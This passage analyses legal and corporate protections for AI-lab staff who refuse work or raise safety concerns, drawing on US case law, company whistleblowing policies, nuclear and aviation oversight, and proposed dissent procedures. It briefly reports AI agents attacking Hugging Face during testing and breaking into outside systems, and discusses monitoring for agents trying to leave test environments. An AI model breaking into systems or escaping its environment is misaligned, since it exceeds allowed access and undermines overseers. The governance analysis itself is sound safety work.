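The leading case on refusing work for professional reasons is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980). Grace Pierce oversaw the development of therapeutic drugs at Ortho, and in 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid treatment for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, a sweetener whose safety was disputed. The team agreed at first that the formula was unsuitable for the United States. A version with less saccharin might have taken about three months to develop.

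In March everyone on the team except Pierce decided to go ahead, apparently because the marketing division had told them to. She told her supervisor that continuing would violate her understanding of the Hippocratic oath. He took her off the project and asked her to choose other projects. Her salary would have stayed the same, but she felt she was being demoted and resigned in June. The court assumed in her favour that the dispute was the only reason she lost her job.

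The court held that an employer may not fire a worker for declining an act that would violate "a clear mandate of public policy". The mandate can come from legislation, regulations or court decisions, and sometimes from a professional code. A code that serves only the profession's interests would not count, which would presumably exclude rules like engineers' old ban on competitive bidding. An employee's personal morals do not count either.

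Pierce lost under this test. The oath speaks generally of doing no harm, and the court thought it did not forbid laboratory work when tests on people would still need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). She had called saccharin controversial but had never said it would harm anyone. The judges feared "chaos" if one doctor's conscience could decide whether a project continued.

Justice Pashman agreed with the test but dissented from the result. He listed four codes on medical experiments, including the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki, and argued that Pierce should have had the chance to prove at trial that the project breached one of them. The majority had a fair answer on substance, since these codes concern experiments on people and Ortho had not yet applied to run any. But Pashman was persuasive on procedure, because the court announced a new test and ended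 Pierce's case in the same decision, before she could try to meet it.

Pierce's defeat suggests that a safety practitioner needs to cite a specific rule, because a promise to put public safety first is about as general as the oath. She should also say what harm she expects and when. An AI practitioner may have a better case than Pierce on this second point, because the court relied heavily on the need for FDA approval before the drug could be given to patients. American developers generally need no regulator's approval to train a frontier model, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any release decision.

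New Jersey's legislature later went further than its court by passing the Conscientious Employee Protection Act (CEPA). The act, as published by FindLaw, protects employees who object to an activity as well as those who refuse to take part. They must reasonably believe that the activity is illegal, fraudulent, or incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on health, safety, welfare or the environment. This standard is more generous than California's rule on refusal.

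Judges still decide what counts as a mandate. In a case brought by Milton Fineman, a doctor, the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (1994) held that a court must find a legal rule or clear mandate before a jury considers retaliation. In a later case published by New Jersey Courts, a worker at the state's medical university won his claim but lost on appeal because the judges considered his belief in a violation unreasonable.

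CEPA is particularly useful to people whose job is safety. Joel Lippman was chief medical officer at Ethicon, a maker of surgical devices, and sat on boards that reviewed its products' risks. He repeatedly argued for recalls or more research, and Ethicon often followed his advice. In spring 2006 it recalled a product he thought dangerous, and on 15 May it fired him, saying he had had an inappropriate relationship with a subordinate. An executive admitted that she knew of no written policy against such relationships and no earlier dismissal for one.

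The trial judge dismissed Lippman's claim against Ethicon because raising safety problems was his job. The Supreme Court of New Jersey unanimously disagreed in *Lippman v. Ethicon* (2015). It held that the state's Conscientious Employee Protection Act protects "watchdog" employees doing their ordinary work, and that they need not exhaust every internal channel first. The ruling let his claim continue but did not decide why Ethicon had fired him.

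A 1997 amendment to CEPA, *P.L. 1997, Chapter 98* (New Jersey Legislature, 1997), goes furthest towards protecting professional judgement. It lets licensed or certified health professionals refuse to take part in what they reasonably believe is "improper quality of patient care", without having to identify a broken law. A legislature could write a similar clause for AI evaluators, but because they aren't licensed, it would have to decide who qualifies.

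Federal civil rights law gives personal conscience some protection. It requires employers to accommodate a worker's religion unless the burden is substantial, and regulators extend this to moral beliefs held as strongly as religious ones. A lifelong pacifist who declines military work might qualify. Courts would probably treat an engineer's view that a particular model is too dangerous as a professional opinion rather than a moral belief, because it is a prediction about a machine.

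### Dangerous work

American workers have a narrow right to refuse work that could kill or seriously injure them. The Supreme Court upheld it in Whirlpool v. Marshall (1980). Two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire screen about 20 feet above a factory floor, less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it and died. Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them.

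The rule protects a worker who refuses a task because she reasonably and in good faith fears death or serious injury, if she has no reasonable alternative and no time to call an inspector. Where possible, she must first ask the employer to fix the hazard. An evaluator might use this right to refuse laboratory work that could infect her with a dangerous pathogen. The right doesn't cover a fear that a model will help somebody else spread the pathogen, because she is not the person in danger at work.

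A few laws cover danger to other people. US federal law protects truck drivers who refuse to drive because they reasonably fear that a vehicle's condition will seriously injure them or the public, if they have asked the employer to fix the problem and it has not done so. British employment law protects an employee who takes steps to protect "himself or other persons" from a danger he reasonably believes to be serious and imminent. In Masiak v City Restaurants (1999), an appeal tribunal held that these words could cover a chef who refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, because diners were "other persons". An AI practitioner could likewise argue that the law covers danger to the public, but she would have trouble showing that the danger was imminent.

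S. 1792, the federal AI whistleblower bill, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, protects people who provide information or who start, testify in or assist an investigation, but it does not mention refusing or objecting to work. If an engineer reported a danger and then declined to work on the model, she could sue if the company fired her for the report, but the company could answer that it fired her for the refusal. Congress could follow the nuclear industry's whistleblower law, which already protects employees who refuse unlawful work after explaining the illegality to their employer. To protect refusals of lawful work as well, the sponsors would need a clause more like the one for truck drivers.

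### Refusing as a group

Federal labour law protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. Complaints about pay, hours or unsafe working conditions clearly qualify. Protection is much less certain for a protest purely about what customers do with a product, because the protest may have too little to do with the employees' own jobs. The law also excludes supervisors, so senior engineers who direct other people's work may not be covered.

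Legal protection depends on the form of a protest as well as its subject. Employees on an ordinary strike stop all work and lose their pay, and the employer may replace them but not fire them for striking. The law generally doesn't protect employees who stay at work on full pay but refuse certain tasks, which labour lawyers call a partial strike. Nor does it protect occupying the employer's premises. Ten engineers who want to keep monitoring a model but refuse to help train it could therefore have less protection than ten who walk out and leave nobody monitoring it. That seems the wrong way round for safety work, although an employer can reasonably object to paying people who choose their own assignments.

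### Five tasks

Suppose a manager at a large frontier developer in California tells an evaluator to change "six successful attempts out of twenty" to "none". She is plainly right to refuse, and the employer can fairly ask only whether she has misunderstood. Section 1102.5(c) probably protects her if the figure is going into a system card, where it could be a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. If the figure is only for an internal memo, she would have to rely on some other law, such as one against fraud. The Pierce opinion mentions an Alabama case in which a worker said a hospital had fired her for refusing to falsify medical records, and the state's courts gave her no remedy.

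An evaluator has had one day for a test that needs twenty, and her manager wants her to sign the evaluation. If it says that she completed the test, she would be making a false statement by signing it. If the manager instead offers a version that says, "We tested for one day and could easily have missed rare behaviour," she has a much weaker reason to refuse, because the statement is true and readers can judge it for themselves. Her best response is often to write that sentence herself and offer to sign it.

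Removing a monitoring safeguard is harder to judge. A manager may tell an engineer to switch off the software that watches for agents trying to leave a test environment. There could be a good reason, such as a fault in the software or a better version due that afternoon. The engineer can fairly ask who approved the change and what will watch the agents in the meantime. If the company promised this monitoring in its published framework, removing it may violate SB 53, and section 1102.5(c) would protect her refusal. If the company promised only "appropriate" monitoring, she may have no protection, even if the danger is the same.

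The largest gap in American legal protection for refusing work affects an engineer who won't train a model because she thinks it is too dangerous. The work is lawful, no code clearly forbids it, and experts disagree about the danger. She also can't rely on the right to refuse dangerous work. New Jersey's Act gives her the best argument, but she would have to find a clear mandate of public policy against training the model. Her employer can fairly ask for her evidence and offer her other work. She can reasonably expect the employer to address that evidence when explaining its decision, and not to penalize her beyond taking her off the assignment.

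Lawful military work usually raises a different question, because an employee may accept every fact about a system and still not want to help build it. Reassigning her is a good solution, and a company can reduce conflict by telling applicants about its military contracts. If it hired her for civilian work and signed the contract later, it has less reason to complain that her objection is a surprise. Her objection could become a safety judgement if she says that a targeting system misidentifies people too often. The company should then examine the error rate, whatever it thinks of her politics.

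### What refusal has achieved and cost

The best-known victory came in 2018, when Google staff opposed Project Maven, the company's contract with the Pentagon to use AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter against it and about a dozen resigned. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) records that Google said in June it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and then published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

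Some Google engineers also refused a specific task that year. Bloomberg reported that a group of nine declined to build an "air gap", a security feature that would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts, and that the company postponed it. The group could delay the work because Google needed their skills and could not quickly replace them.

The employees got Google out of Maven, but those who wanted to keep AI out of drone warfare failed, because the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. In February 2025, Google also dropped the ban on weapons from its principles.

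Ten of the 25 collective actions that Nedzhvetskaya and Tan examined opposed particular corporate contracts. In one, Microsoft employees asked the company not to bid for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud computing contract. Microsoft bid anyway and won, but the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021 after a long legal fight with Amazon, which had also bid.

Employees fared much worse after protesting against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract that Google and Amazon hold with the Israeli government. In April 2024, workers held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California. Google kept the contract and fired 28 people the next day and, by the organisers' count, about 50 in all. It said they had disrupted offices and impeded colleagues, but some of those dismissed said they had only watched or talked to protesters.

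Microsoft dismissed several employees in 2025 after protests against its work for the Israeli military. Two workers interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary event in April, and others occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith, in August. In September Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. Smith credited the newspaper's reporting. The protests kept attention on the subject and may have helped, but the evidence for the Guardian's influence is much stronger.

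Officially, Google and Microsoft fired these workers for disruption, not for declining assignments. Their cases show the risk of occupying an executive's office, but we can learn less from them about what happens to an engineer who quietly asks for different work. Quiet requests rarely reach the news, whether or not the manager agrees. One worker interviewed for *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) thought that militant unionism carried higher risks but could win more. The dismissals support the point about risk, but there is still little evidence from AI companies that militant unionism could win more.

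Military work divided AI staff again in 2026. In February the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse those uses too. OpenAI soon reached an agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar protections. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the agreement in March.

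Jasmine Wang and hundreds of her OpenAI colleagues signed "Pacing the Frontier," a July 2026 letter calling for slower AI development. Signing carried less risk because it did not require anyone to stop work. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in an essay with a similar title. Staff opinion may have made that easier for him, but AI agents had also broken into outside systems that summer, which would have pushed him the same way.

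Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic a few days before the essay. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and had previously worked at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that his post went viral. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. This sacrifice suggests that he was sincere, though his forecast could still be wrong.

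Coxon probably brought the argument to many people who had never heard it. It is much less clear that he changed Anthropic's plans, because an essay published days after a resignation may have been started weeks earlier. His departure also left one fewer person at Anthropic who shared his fears.

### What engineers feel able to refuse

In *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it*, a Stack Overflow blog article, Widder (2022) argued that software engineers could "vote with our feet". They were in such demand, he wrote, that they could leave over an ethical concern with little or no loss of pay. His later research was less optimistic. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21, across five continents, about ethical concerns at work. It found that even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, because of their own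 insecure position or their organisation's incentives. It recommends helping practitioners to build collective power as well as teaching them to spot problems.

IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) summarises a 2024 survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said they would turn a blind eye if work put them in a compromising position. The true share who would do so may be higher, since people tend to describe themselves as braver than they are. But few of these developers can have faced a dilemma as serious as working on a model that helps to build a weapon.

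Needing money is an obvious reason to do work one objects to. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes how its teachers took students through a dispute in which an employee objects to a task, is told that it is simply her job, objects again and is threatened with dismissal. The teachers told students that this threat would make some people give in, especially those with a mortgage or a family. One designer in *Charting the Moral Universe* would not tell anybody to turn down work they needed to afford food, and suggested doing it as honestly as possible.

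Some practitioners may not see the decision as theirs. The AI practitioners in Orr and Davis's 2020 study, which Ryan and colleagues reviewed, tended to hold policymakers and organisations responsible for deciding what was ethical. That is reasonable for many questions, but it works badly if policymakers have passed no law and the organisation itself wants the work done.

None of these studies measured refusal by frontier safety staff, who earn far more than most developers and have rarer skills. They can more easily afford to lose a job, but many also have more equity to lose and few other places to do the same work. It would be useful to survey a random sample of them about what they had actually declined in the past year and what happened next.

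### Whether refusing does any good

The most common objection to refusing work is that someone less careful will do it. This is persuasive only if care would make the work safer. A careful engineer may train a dangerous model more safely than her replacement would, so the objection is a serious reason to stay on a risky project. But it is a poor reason to obey an order to lie, because care doesn't make falsifying a result any safer.

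Whether an engineer reduces the risk by refusing to work on a dangerous training run depends partly on how likely her refusal is to stop it. As an invented example, suppose the run carries a 3% chance of a serious accident if she works on it and 4% if a replacement does, and that her refusal has probability p of stopping it. Refusing leaves a risk of (1 − p) × 4%, which is lower than 3% only if p is greater than 25%. Few individuals have that much influence, but a group of ten specialists might, and so might one person whose refusal leads others to look at the evidence. The calculation leaves out her own responsibility. Many people think it wrong to take part in something gravely dangerous even if it will happen without them.

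Employers worry that a small minority could block a lawful decision. The judges in Pierce had this in mind when they wrote of chaos, but Ortho could replace Pierce on the project. An individual's refusal blocks the work only when nobody else can do it. That can happen at AI companies, as Google's nine engineers showed, but a company can reduce the risk by training more than one person for each critical task. The worry is more serious if refusers also try to stop willing colleagues by withholding access or deleting code. An employer can forbid that without forcing anyone to work against her conscience.

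Practitioners who are thinking of leaving also hear that they would do more good by staying, and there is evidence for this. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and they could not have tested the model from outside. However, staying helps only if the company acts on some of the concerns its employees raise, and an employee's salary, unvested equity and friends at work all make her want to believe that her presence matters. She can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her leave, such as an order to misreport a result, and telling someone outside the company who will remind her of it.

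## Internal channels, dissent procedures and protected posts

An employee who stays to argue her case needs a way to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all said they offer such a channel, but only OpenAI and Anthropic have published a policy explaining how it works.

### What the companies promise

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on each of 29 criteria. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The institute gave a zero on any criterion for which it found no information. It also counted what companies told it in a survey, so Google came second without publishing its policy.

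The table combines the companies' documents with the institute's findings. "None found" may mean only that the company disclosed nothing.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | Only the part on breaches of its safety framework | No, but its code of conduct is | No, but its code of conduct is | No |
| Who receives a safety concern? | Managers and colleagues first, then Compliance or a hotline | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if it concerns that officer | Several channels listed in the code | Under planned rules, two senior AI executives and a governance body | A designated role oversees reports |
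| Can staff stay anonymous? | Yes, and still receive replies | Yes, and still receive replies | No two-way anonymous channel found | Yes, under planned rules | No two-way anonymous channel found |
| Score for investigators' independence, expertise and resources | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Deadlines for a response | For misconduct reports only | None found | Very little found | None found | None found |
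| Appeal against the outcome | None found | None found | Partial | None found | None found |
| Protection for honest mistakes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from AI safety concerns. If an employee reports that a colleague deliberately broke a safety policy, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, investigates if the allegation is credible, and normally sends an update within 30 days. If the employee reports that a model could help someone make a pathogen, and nobody has broken a rule, the Compliance team asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team may then pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the Board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for this process, which it says "is not considered a formal investigation".

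The procedures differ because a disagreement about evidence may have no culprit to investigate. But a red-teamer's most typical concern gets the weaker procedure. The institute gave OpenAI full marks for its deadlines, although they don't cover that concern. Compliance also decides whether to escalate it. AIWI found nothing in the policy about how an employee could appeal or go directly to the Board's committee.

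Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), other policies, not yet public at the time, cover everything else. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside vendor, and their reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. That officer also has a say in release decisions, so an employee who thinks a release broke the policy may well be complaining about the officer's own decision. In that case the report goes to the president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. A route to an independent director would avoid both problems. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety concerns.

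Meta told the institute that it was still writing its rules for AI risks. The institute thought Meta's existing policy was reasonable as written, but said the company undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The safety framework that xAI (2026) published in June lists "employee escalation" as one way the company may learn of an incident, but doesn't explain how an employee would escalate one.

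The institute's scores are only a rough guide. For example, it gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes a hotline that lets Compliance and an anonymous employee exchange messages.

All five companies promise to protect people who are honestly wrong. OpenAI's policy requires a reasonable belief that the concern needs attention, and excludes only reports that the employee knows to be false or misleading. OpenAI also promises not to punish anyone for refusing to take part in misconduct. But protection for reporting a concern doesn't excuse other breaches. The same policy lists "using non-approved communication channels" as misconduct. OpenAI published the policy almost nine months before it dismissed three researchers partly over their use of Signal.

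### California's required channel and the campaign for publication

SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The company must update the person who made a report every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken, and it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter. According to the Institute for Law & AI, only covered safety staff can use the channel to report catastrophic risks, but all employees can most likely use it to report violations of law.

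AIWI noticed that OpenAI's policy mentions neither the monthly updates nor the quarterly reports. OpenAI must still provide both, but an employee who reads only the policy won't know to ask for them. The quarterly report matters most for independence because it brings concerns to directors even if every manager has dismissed them. But company staff will probably write the summary the directors read. Ganz and Koch recommend making the channel independent of executives and the legal team, putting the board in charge of it, and ideally letting staff report directly to the board.

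AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for companies to publish their policies, with more than 35 signatories. Its campaign page, AIWI's *AI Companies*, argues that these policies contain no trade secrets and that manufacturers and banks already publish theirs. OpenAI had published a policy in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey from that November, Anthropic said that it had a policy but hadn't made it public. It published part of the policy a few weeks later. The campaign may have helped, but SB 53 was about to take effect, and Anthropic may simply have been getting ready for it. Another company responded less warmly. AIWI said that it had received a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

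Publishing a policy lets outsiders check its wording but not whether it works. AIWI therefore also asks for figures on how many reports a company receives, what became of them, whether the people who made them were satisfied, and how many of those people later left. No AI company publishes these figures. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published some statistics on whistleblowing cases.

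A high number of reports can be a good sign. Another study on AIWI's page, a George Washington University analysis of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms, found that firms with more reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The reports may have prevented trouble, or well-run firms may be better at encouraging people to speak. A developer that boasts of receiving no reports hasn't shown that its staff have no concerns, because they may not know how to raise them. In AIWI's own interviews, many current and former AI staff did not know or understand their company's reporting system, and one was uncomfortable even asking about it.

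Reporting internally also carries a risk of retaliation. AIWI writes that about 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in the retaliation cases the SEC documented. These figures describe different groups, but if they described the same one, internal reporters would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the regulator: (95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) = 6.3. The true ratio could be quite different, but a higher risk for internal reporters makes sense because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

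### Why a channel is not enough

An internal channel helps an employee deliver a warning, but it doesn't ensure that the company will keep employing people to look for dangers. Whoever sets a safety team's budget can limit how much it finds, and whoever can dissolve the team can end its work without retaliating against any individual.

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. The company said it was integrating the members more deeply across its research to help achieve its safety goals. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a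 backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Fortune later reported that the team had never received the promised 20%.

In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, six or seven people whose job was to help staff and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI had formed the team in September 2024, and called its closure a routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company. The members moved to similar work elsewhere in the company, and the team's leader, Josh Achiam, became chief futurist. The team did not test models, so its closure probably mattered less for risk assessment than the end of Superalignment or the reorganisation of the Preparedness team that August.

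OpenAI's argument for integration is reasonable, because a safety researcher who works beside the people training a model hears about problems earlier and can fix some the same day. But after the move she may report to someone whose success depends on the model, and the company may no longer have a safety leader who can ask the board for more computing power or complain when the company breaks a promise. A company could keep the benefits by seating specialists with product teams while a separate safety manager sets their pay and reviews their work.

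The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. That would give the group a veto, but the veto would do little to constrain executives if they could replace the group's members.

### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, lets its own staff dissent in two ways. An employee who disagrees with a document awaiting signature can decline to concur and write down her reasons. Managers must respond in writing, and the exchange stays with the document when it goes to the official who signs it. If the agency has already taken a position, she can file a "differing professional opinion". As of 2014, that procedure worked like this:

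1. The employee tries to settle the matter informally. If that fails, she submits a statement of the agency's view, her own view, and what could happen if the agency is wrong.
2. A programme manager checks that the dispute falls within the procedure.
3. A senior official appoints a panel of three, including one member from a list the employee proposes.
4. The panel interviews her, examines the evidence and writes a report.
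5. The senior official decides and gives her the reasons in writing.
6. She may appeal to the agency's most senior career official.
7. The agency can publish the file if she wants it to.

Michael Peck, who had been the senior NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used both procedures. He argued that the plant was operating even though no one had shown, to the standard its licence required, that it could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. He filed his opinion in July 2013. The panel disagreed, the senior official rejected his case in May 2014, and his appeal failed that September. The plant kept running, and the NRC maintained throughout that it was safe. Peck still got a reasoned answer from people he had helped to choose, and the public could read the file.

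The case took fourteen months, and an AI developer may release several models in that time. A formal procedure also doesn't remove the fear of using it. In an internal NRC study in 2018, some employees said they believed they had suffered for dissenting. Their accounts are perceptions rather than findings, but colleagues who hear them may still keep quiet.

AI developers have more in common with the companies the NRC regulates. The NRC expects those companies to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise concerns and managers review them promptly, put the most important first, and tell the employee the result. This policy is not binding, but a separate regulation forbids retaliation, and the NRC can fine companies that break it.

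The Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut shows how much pressure a regulator can put on a company to protect staff who raise safety concerns. By 1996 all three of its reactors were shut down, after years of safety problems and staff complaints that the owner, Northeast Utilities, punished people who reported such problems. That October the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the company to write a plan for handling employees' concerns and to hire an NRC-approved outside firm to oversee it. The company had to satisfy the NRC that conditions had improved before it could restart a reactor, and the first did not restart until mid-1998. Idle reactors are very expensive, so the company had a strong commercial reason to treat critics better. No American regulator has comparable power to keep an AI model offline until the developer's staff feel able to raise concerns.

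The NRC can also act before anyone proves a case of retaliation. In a March 2016 letter, it told the Tennessee Valley Authority that operators at the Watts Bar plant did not feel free to raise safety concerns, and asked how the company would address this. An AI regulator with this power could act when many staff report in surveys that they are afraid to raise concerns, without waiting for a dismissed tester to win in court.

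### Data protection officers

European law protects the post of data protection officer inside ordinary companies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations that handle personal data to appoint such an officer, who advises them on the law and monitors whether they follow it. Under Article 38(3), the organisation may not instruct the officer on how to do those tasks, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing them. The officer must also report directly to the highest level of management. The article also requires the organisation to give the officer adequate resources and forbids duties that create a conflict of interest.

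Despite the protection against dismissal, an organisation can still remove the officer for an unrelated reason or abolish the job. German law closes much of this gap by requiring "just cause" to dismiss an officer whom the company is legally required to appoint, and this protection lasts for a year after the appointment ends.

In 2018 a company called Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer, who was also its head of legal affairs, within six months of appointing her. It said it was restructuring and outsourcing both functions. German courts held that the restructuring wasn't the just cause that the German rule requires. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country may give officers stronger protection than the GDPR does, as long as this doesn't undermine the GDPR's aims, for instance by keeping an unqualified officer in the job. If a similar law covered AI safety leads,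 an employer could not dismiss one just because it was reorganising.

The ban on conflicts of interest has also had some effect. In 2020 Belgium's data protection authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its data protection officer also ran compliance, risk management and internal audit. He was therefore checking decisions he had helped to make. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a similar difficulty when he receives complaints about releases he approved.

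European regulators surveyed data protection officers and their employers in 2023 and received more than 17,000 replies. They found that some officers lacked resources, had conflicting duties or did not report to top management as the law requires. These officers can also point to a detailed statute and a regulator that can impose large fines, while a safety lead often has only her employer's framework. The data protection officer role is therefore better evidence for how to protect a post than for how much difference the protected person will make.

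### Boeing's delegated engineers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do some of the checks on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint the Boeing engineers who did this work, and they answered to it directly. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, Boeing chose and supervised the engineers, and the FAA oversaw their unit as a whole.

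Boeing surveyed these engineers in 2016. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A House of Representatives committee published the figures in 2020 after investigating two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. Boeing had evidence of a problem two years before the first crash, though the survey doesn't show that pressure caused either one.

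In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which prohibited supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with a delegated engineer's work, whether by harassment, threats or conflicting duties. It also required the FAA to approve each engineer's appointment, to assign FAA advisers to the engineers, and to let the two communicate directly, so that an engineer under pressure could contact someone outside the company.

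The later evidence is mixed:

- **August 2021.** The FAA told Boeing that 35% of a small sample of its delegated engineers had reported undue pressure or other obstacles to their independence. The sample and questions differed from Boeing's in 2016, so the lower figure doesn't prove an improvement, and the requirement for individual approvals had not yet taken effect.
- **February 2024.** An expert panel set up under the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised the management of its unit and so reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But it found that managers could still retaliate through an engineer's salary and her ranking for layoffs.
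- **September 2025.** The FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of violations. In one of them, it said, an employee outside the unit had pressed a delegated engineer to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the engineer had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

The last case is discouraging because it happened about three years after the Act passed, but the engineer held to their judgement and the regulator found out. The fine would be less than Boeing's revenue for half an hour. The panel's finding about pay and layoffs is probably the most useful for AI companies. A developer could forbid threats and give its evaluators a hotline, yet still let a manager who wants the model released decide their bonuses.

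### Attaching a dissent to a release decision

An AI company could adapt the NRC's non-concurrence procedure to its own releases. Suppose OpenAI's red-teamer thinks that the Capabilities Report understates her result on biological weapons. The company could handle her objection in these steps:

1. Before the Safety Advisory Group meets, anyone who worked on the tests may write up to two pages of dissent.
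2. The report's editor attaches the pages unchanged.
3. The group, and then the chief executive, write down whether they accept the finding and why.
4. The dissent and both replies go to the Board's Safety and Security Committee before the release.
5. If the red-teamer thinks the replies ignore her point, she has two days to ask the committee to look again. The release goes ahead on schedule unless the committee stops it.

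This would rarely delay a release by more than a few days. A panel like the one that heard Peck would be too slow here, but it could settle questions that affect many releases, such as whether a test method is sound.

Leaders could still treat the replies as a formality and write "considered and rejected" every time. Each year, an outside reader could check a sample of replies and tell the board whether they answered the objections. The directors should also ask why if nobody has dissented in ten releases.

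Capture is harder to prevent. A manager can talk a tester out of writing anything, or choose testers who seldom object. Company lawyers may also discourage dissents because a plaintiff could use them in court. AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy doesn't rule out the company claiming legal privilege over discussions of reports. A legal duty to keep the record would help, since managers could no longer treat the existence of a dissent as a sign of disloyalty.

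### Requiring board consent to dismiss a safety lead

EU banking law forbids a bank to remove its head of risk management without the prior approval of the board in its supervisory role. An AI company could adopt the same rule for the person who leads its risk assessments. Management would give the independent directors its reasons in writing, and the safety lead would see those reasons and reply. The directors would then hear from her without executives in the room before voting.

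The rule would need to cover more than dismissal, since Leistritz tried to abolish its officer's job and Boeing's managers kept control over pay and layoff rankings. A company should also need consent to dissolve the team, demote its leader, or cut its pay or computing budget by more than an agreed amount. Under such a rule, OpenAI could still have merged Superalignment into its other research teams, but its directors would have had to hear the case against the merger first.

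If the company suspects its safety lead of stealing model weights, it can't wait for a board meeting. It could suspend her on full pay, cut off her access immediately, and bring the matter to the directors within two weeks. Meanwhile, a deputy would take over her role in any release decision, so that executives could not use the suspension to get a model approved without a safety lead.

The directors may approve whatever management asks. BART's board backed its managers by a large majority even after hearing the engineers' criticisms in public. Directors who owe their seats to the chief executive are especially likely to defer, which is an argument for letting an outside body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust share the decision. The safety lead may also be captured if she grows close to the executives or enjoys her position too much to risk a quarrel. A single fixed term of four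 or five years would reduce that danger, since she could not be reappointed. It would also limit the harm from an incompetent lead whom the board was reluctant to remove.

This rule protects one person. The testers who report to her would remain at-will employees, so her protection would extend to them only if she controlled their pay and promotions.

### Giving a written reply to each concern

OpenAI could extend the deadlines it already sets for misconduct reports to AI safety concerns. Compliance would acknowledge each concern within two business days. Within 30 days, someone with relevant expertise would explain in writing how the company understood the concern, what evidence it examined, what it decided and who decided it. If the concern involved a release due sooner, the employee would get the reply before the release. The quarterly report to directors would include the original concern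 and the reply, so directors would not have to depend on a summary.

The work would be manageable. If a company had 3,000 employees and each raised one concern every two years, it would receive 125 a month. At three hours each, these would take 375 hours a month, which would occupy two to three full-time specialists. The numbers are invented, and a few difficult concerns would take weeks, but the total cost would be small compared with that of training a frontier model. Several people who raise the same issue could share a reply.

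The main danger is that the company will answer dissent with template replies. To check for this, it could ask each employee who raised a concern whether the reply addressed their point, and publish the share who said yes. This would also give outsiders some of the figures AIWI wants. Some employees will say no because they lost the argument, so the trend over several years would be more informative than any single figure.

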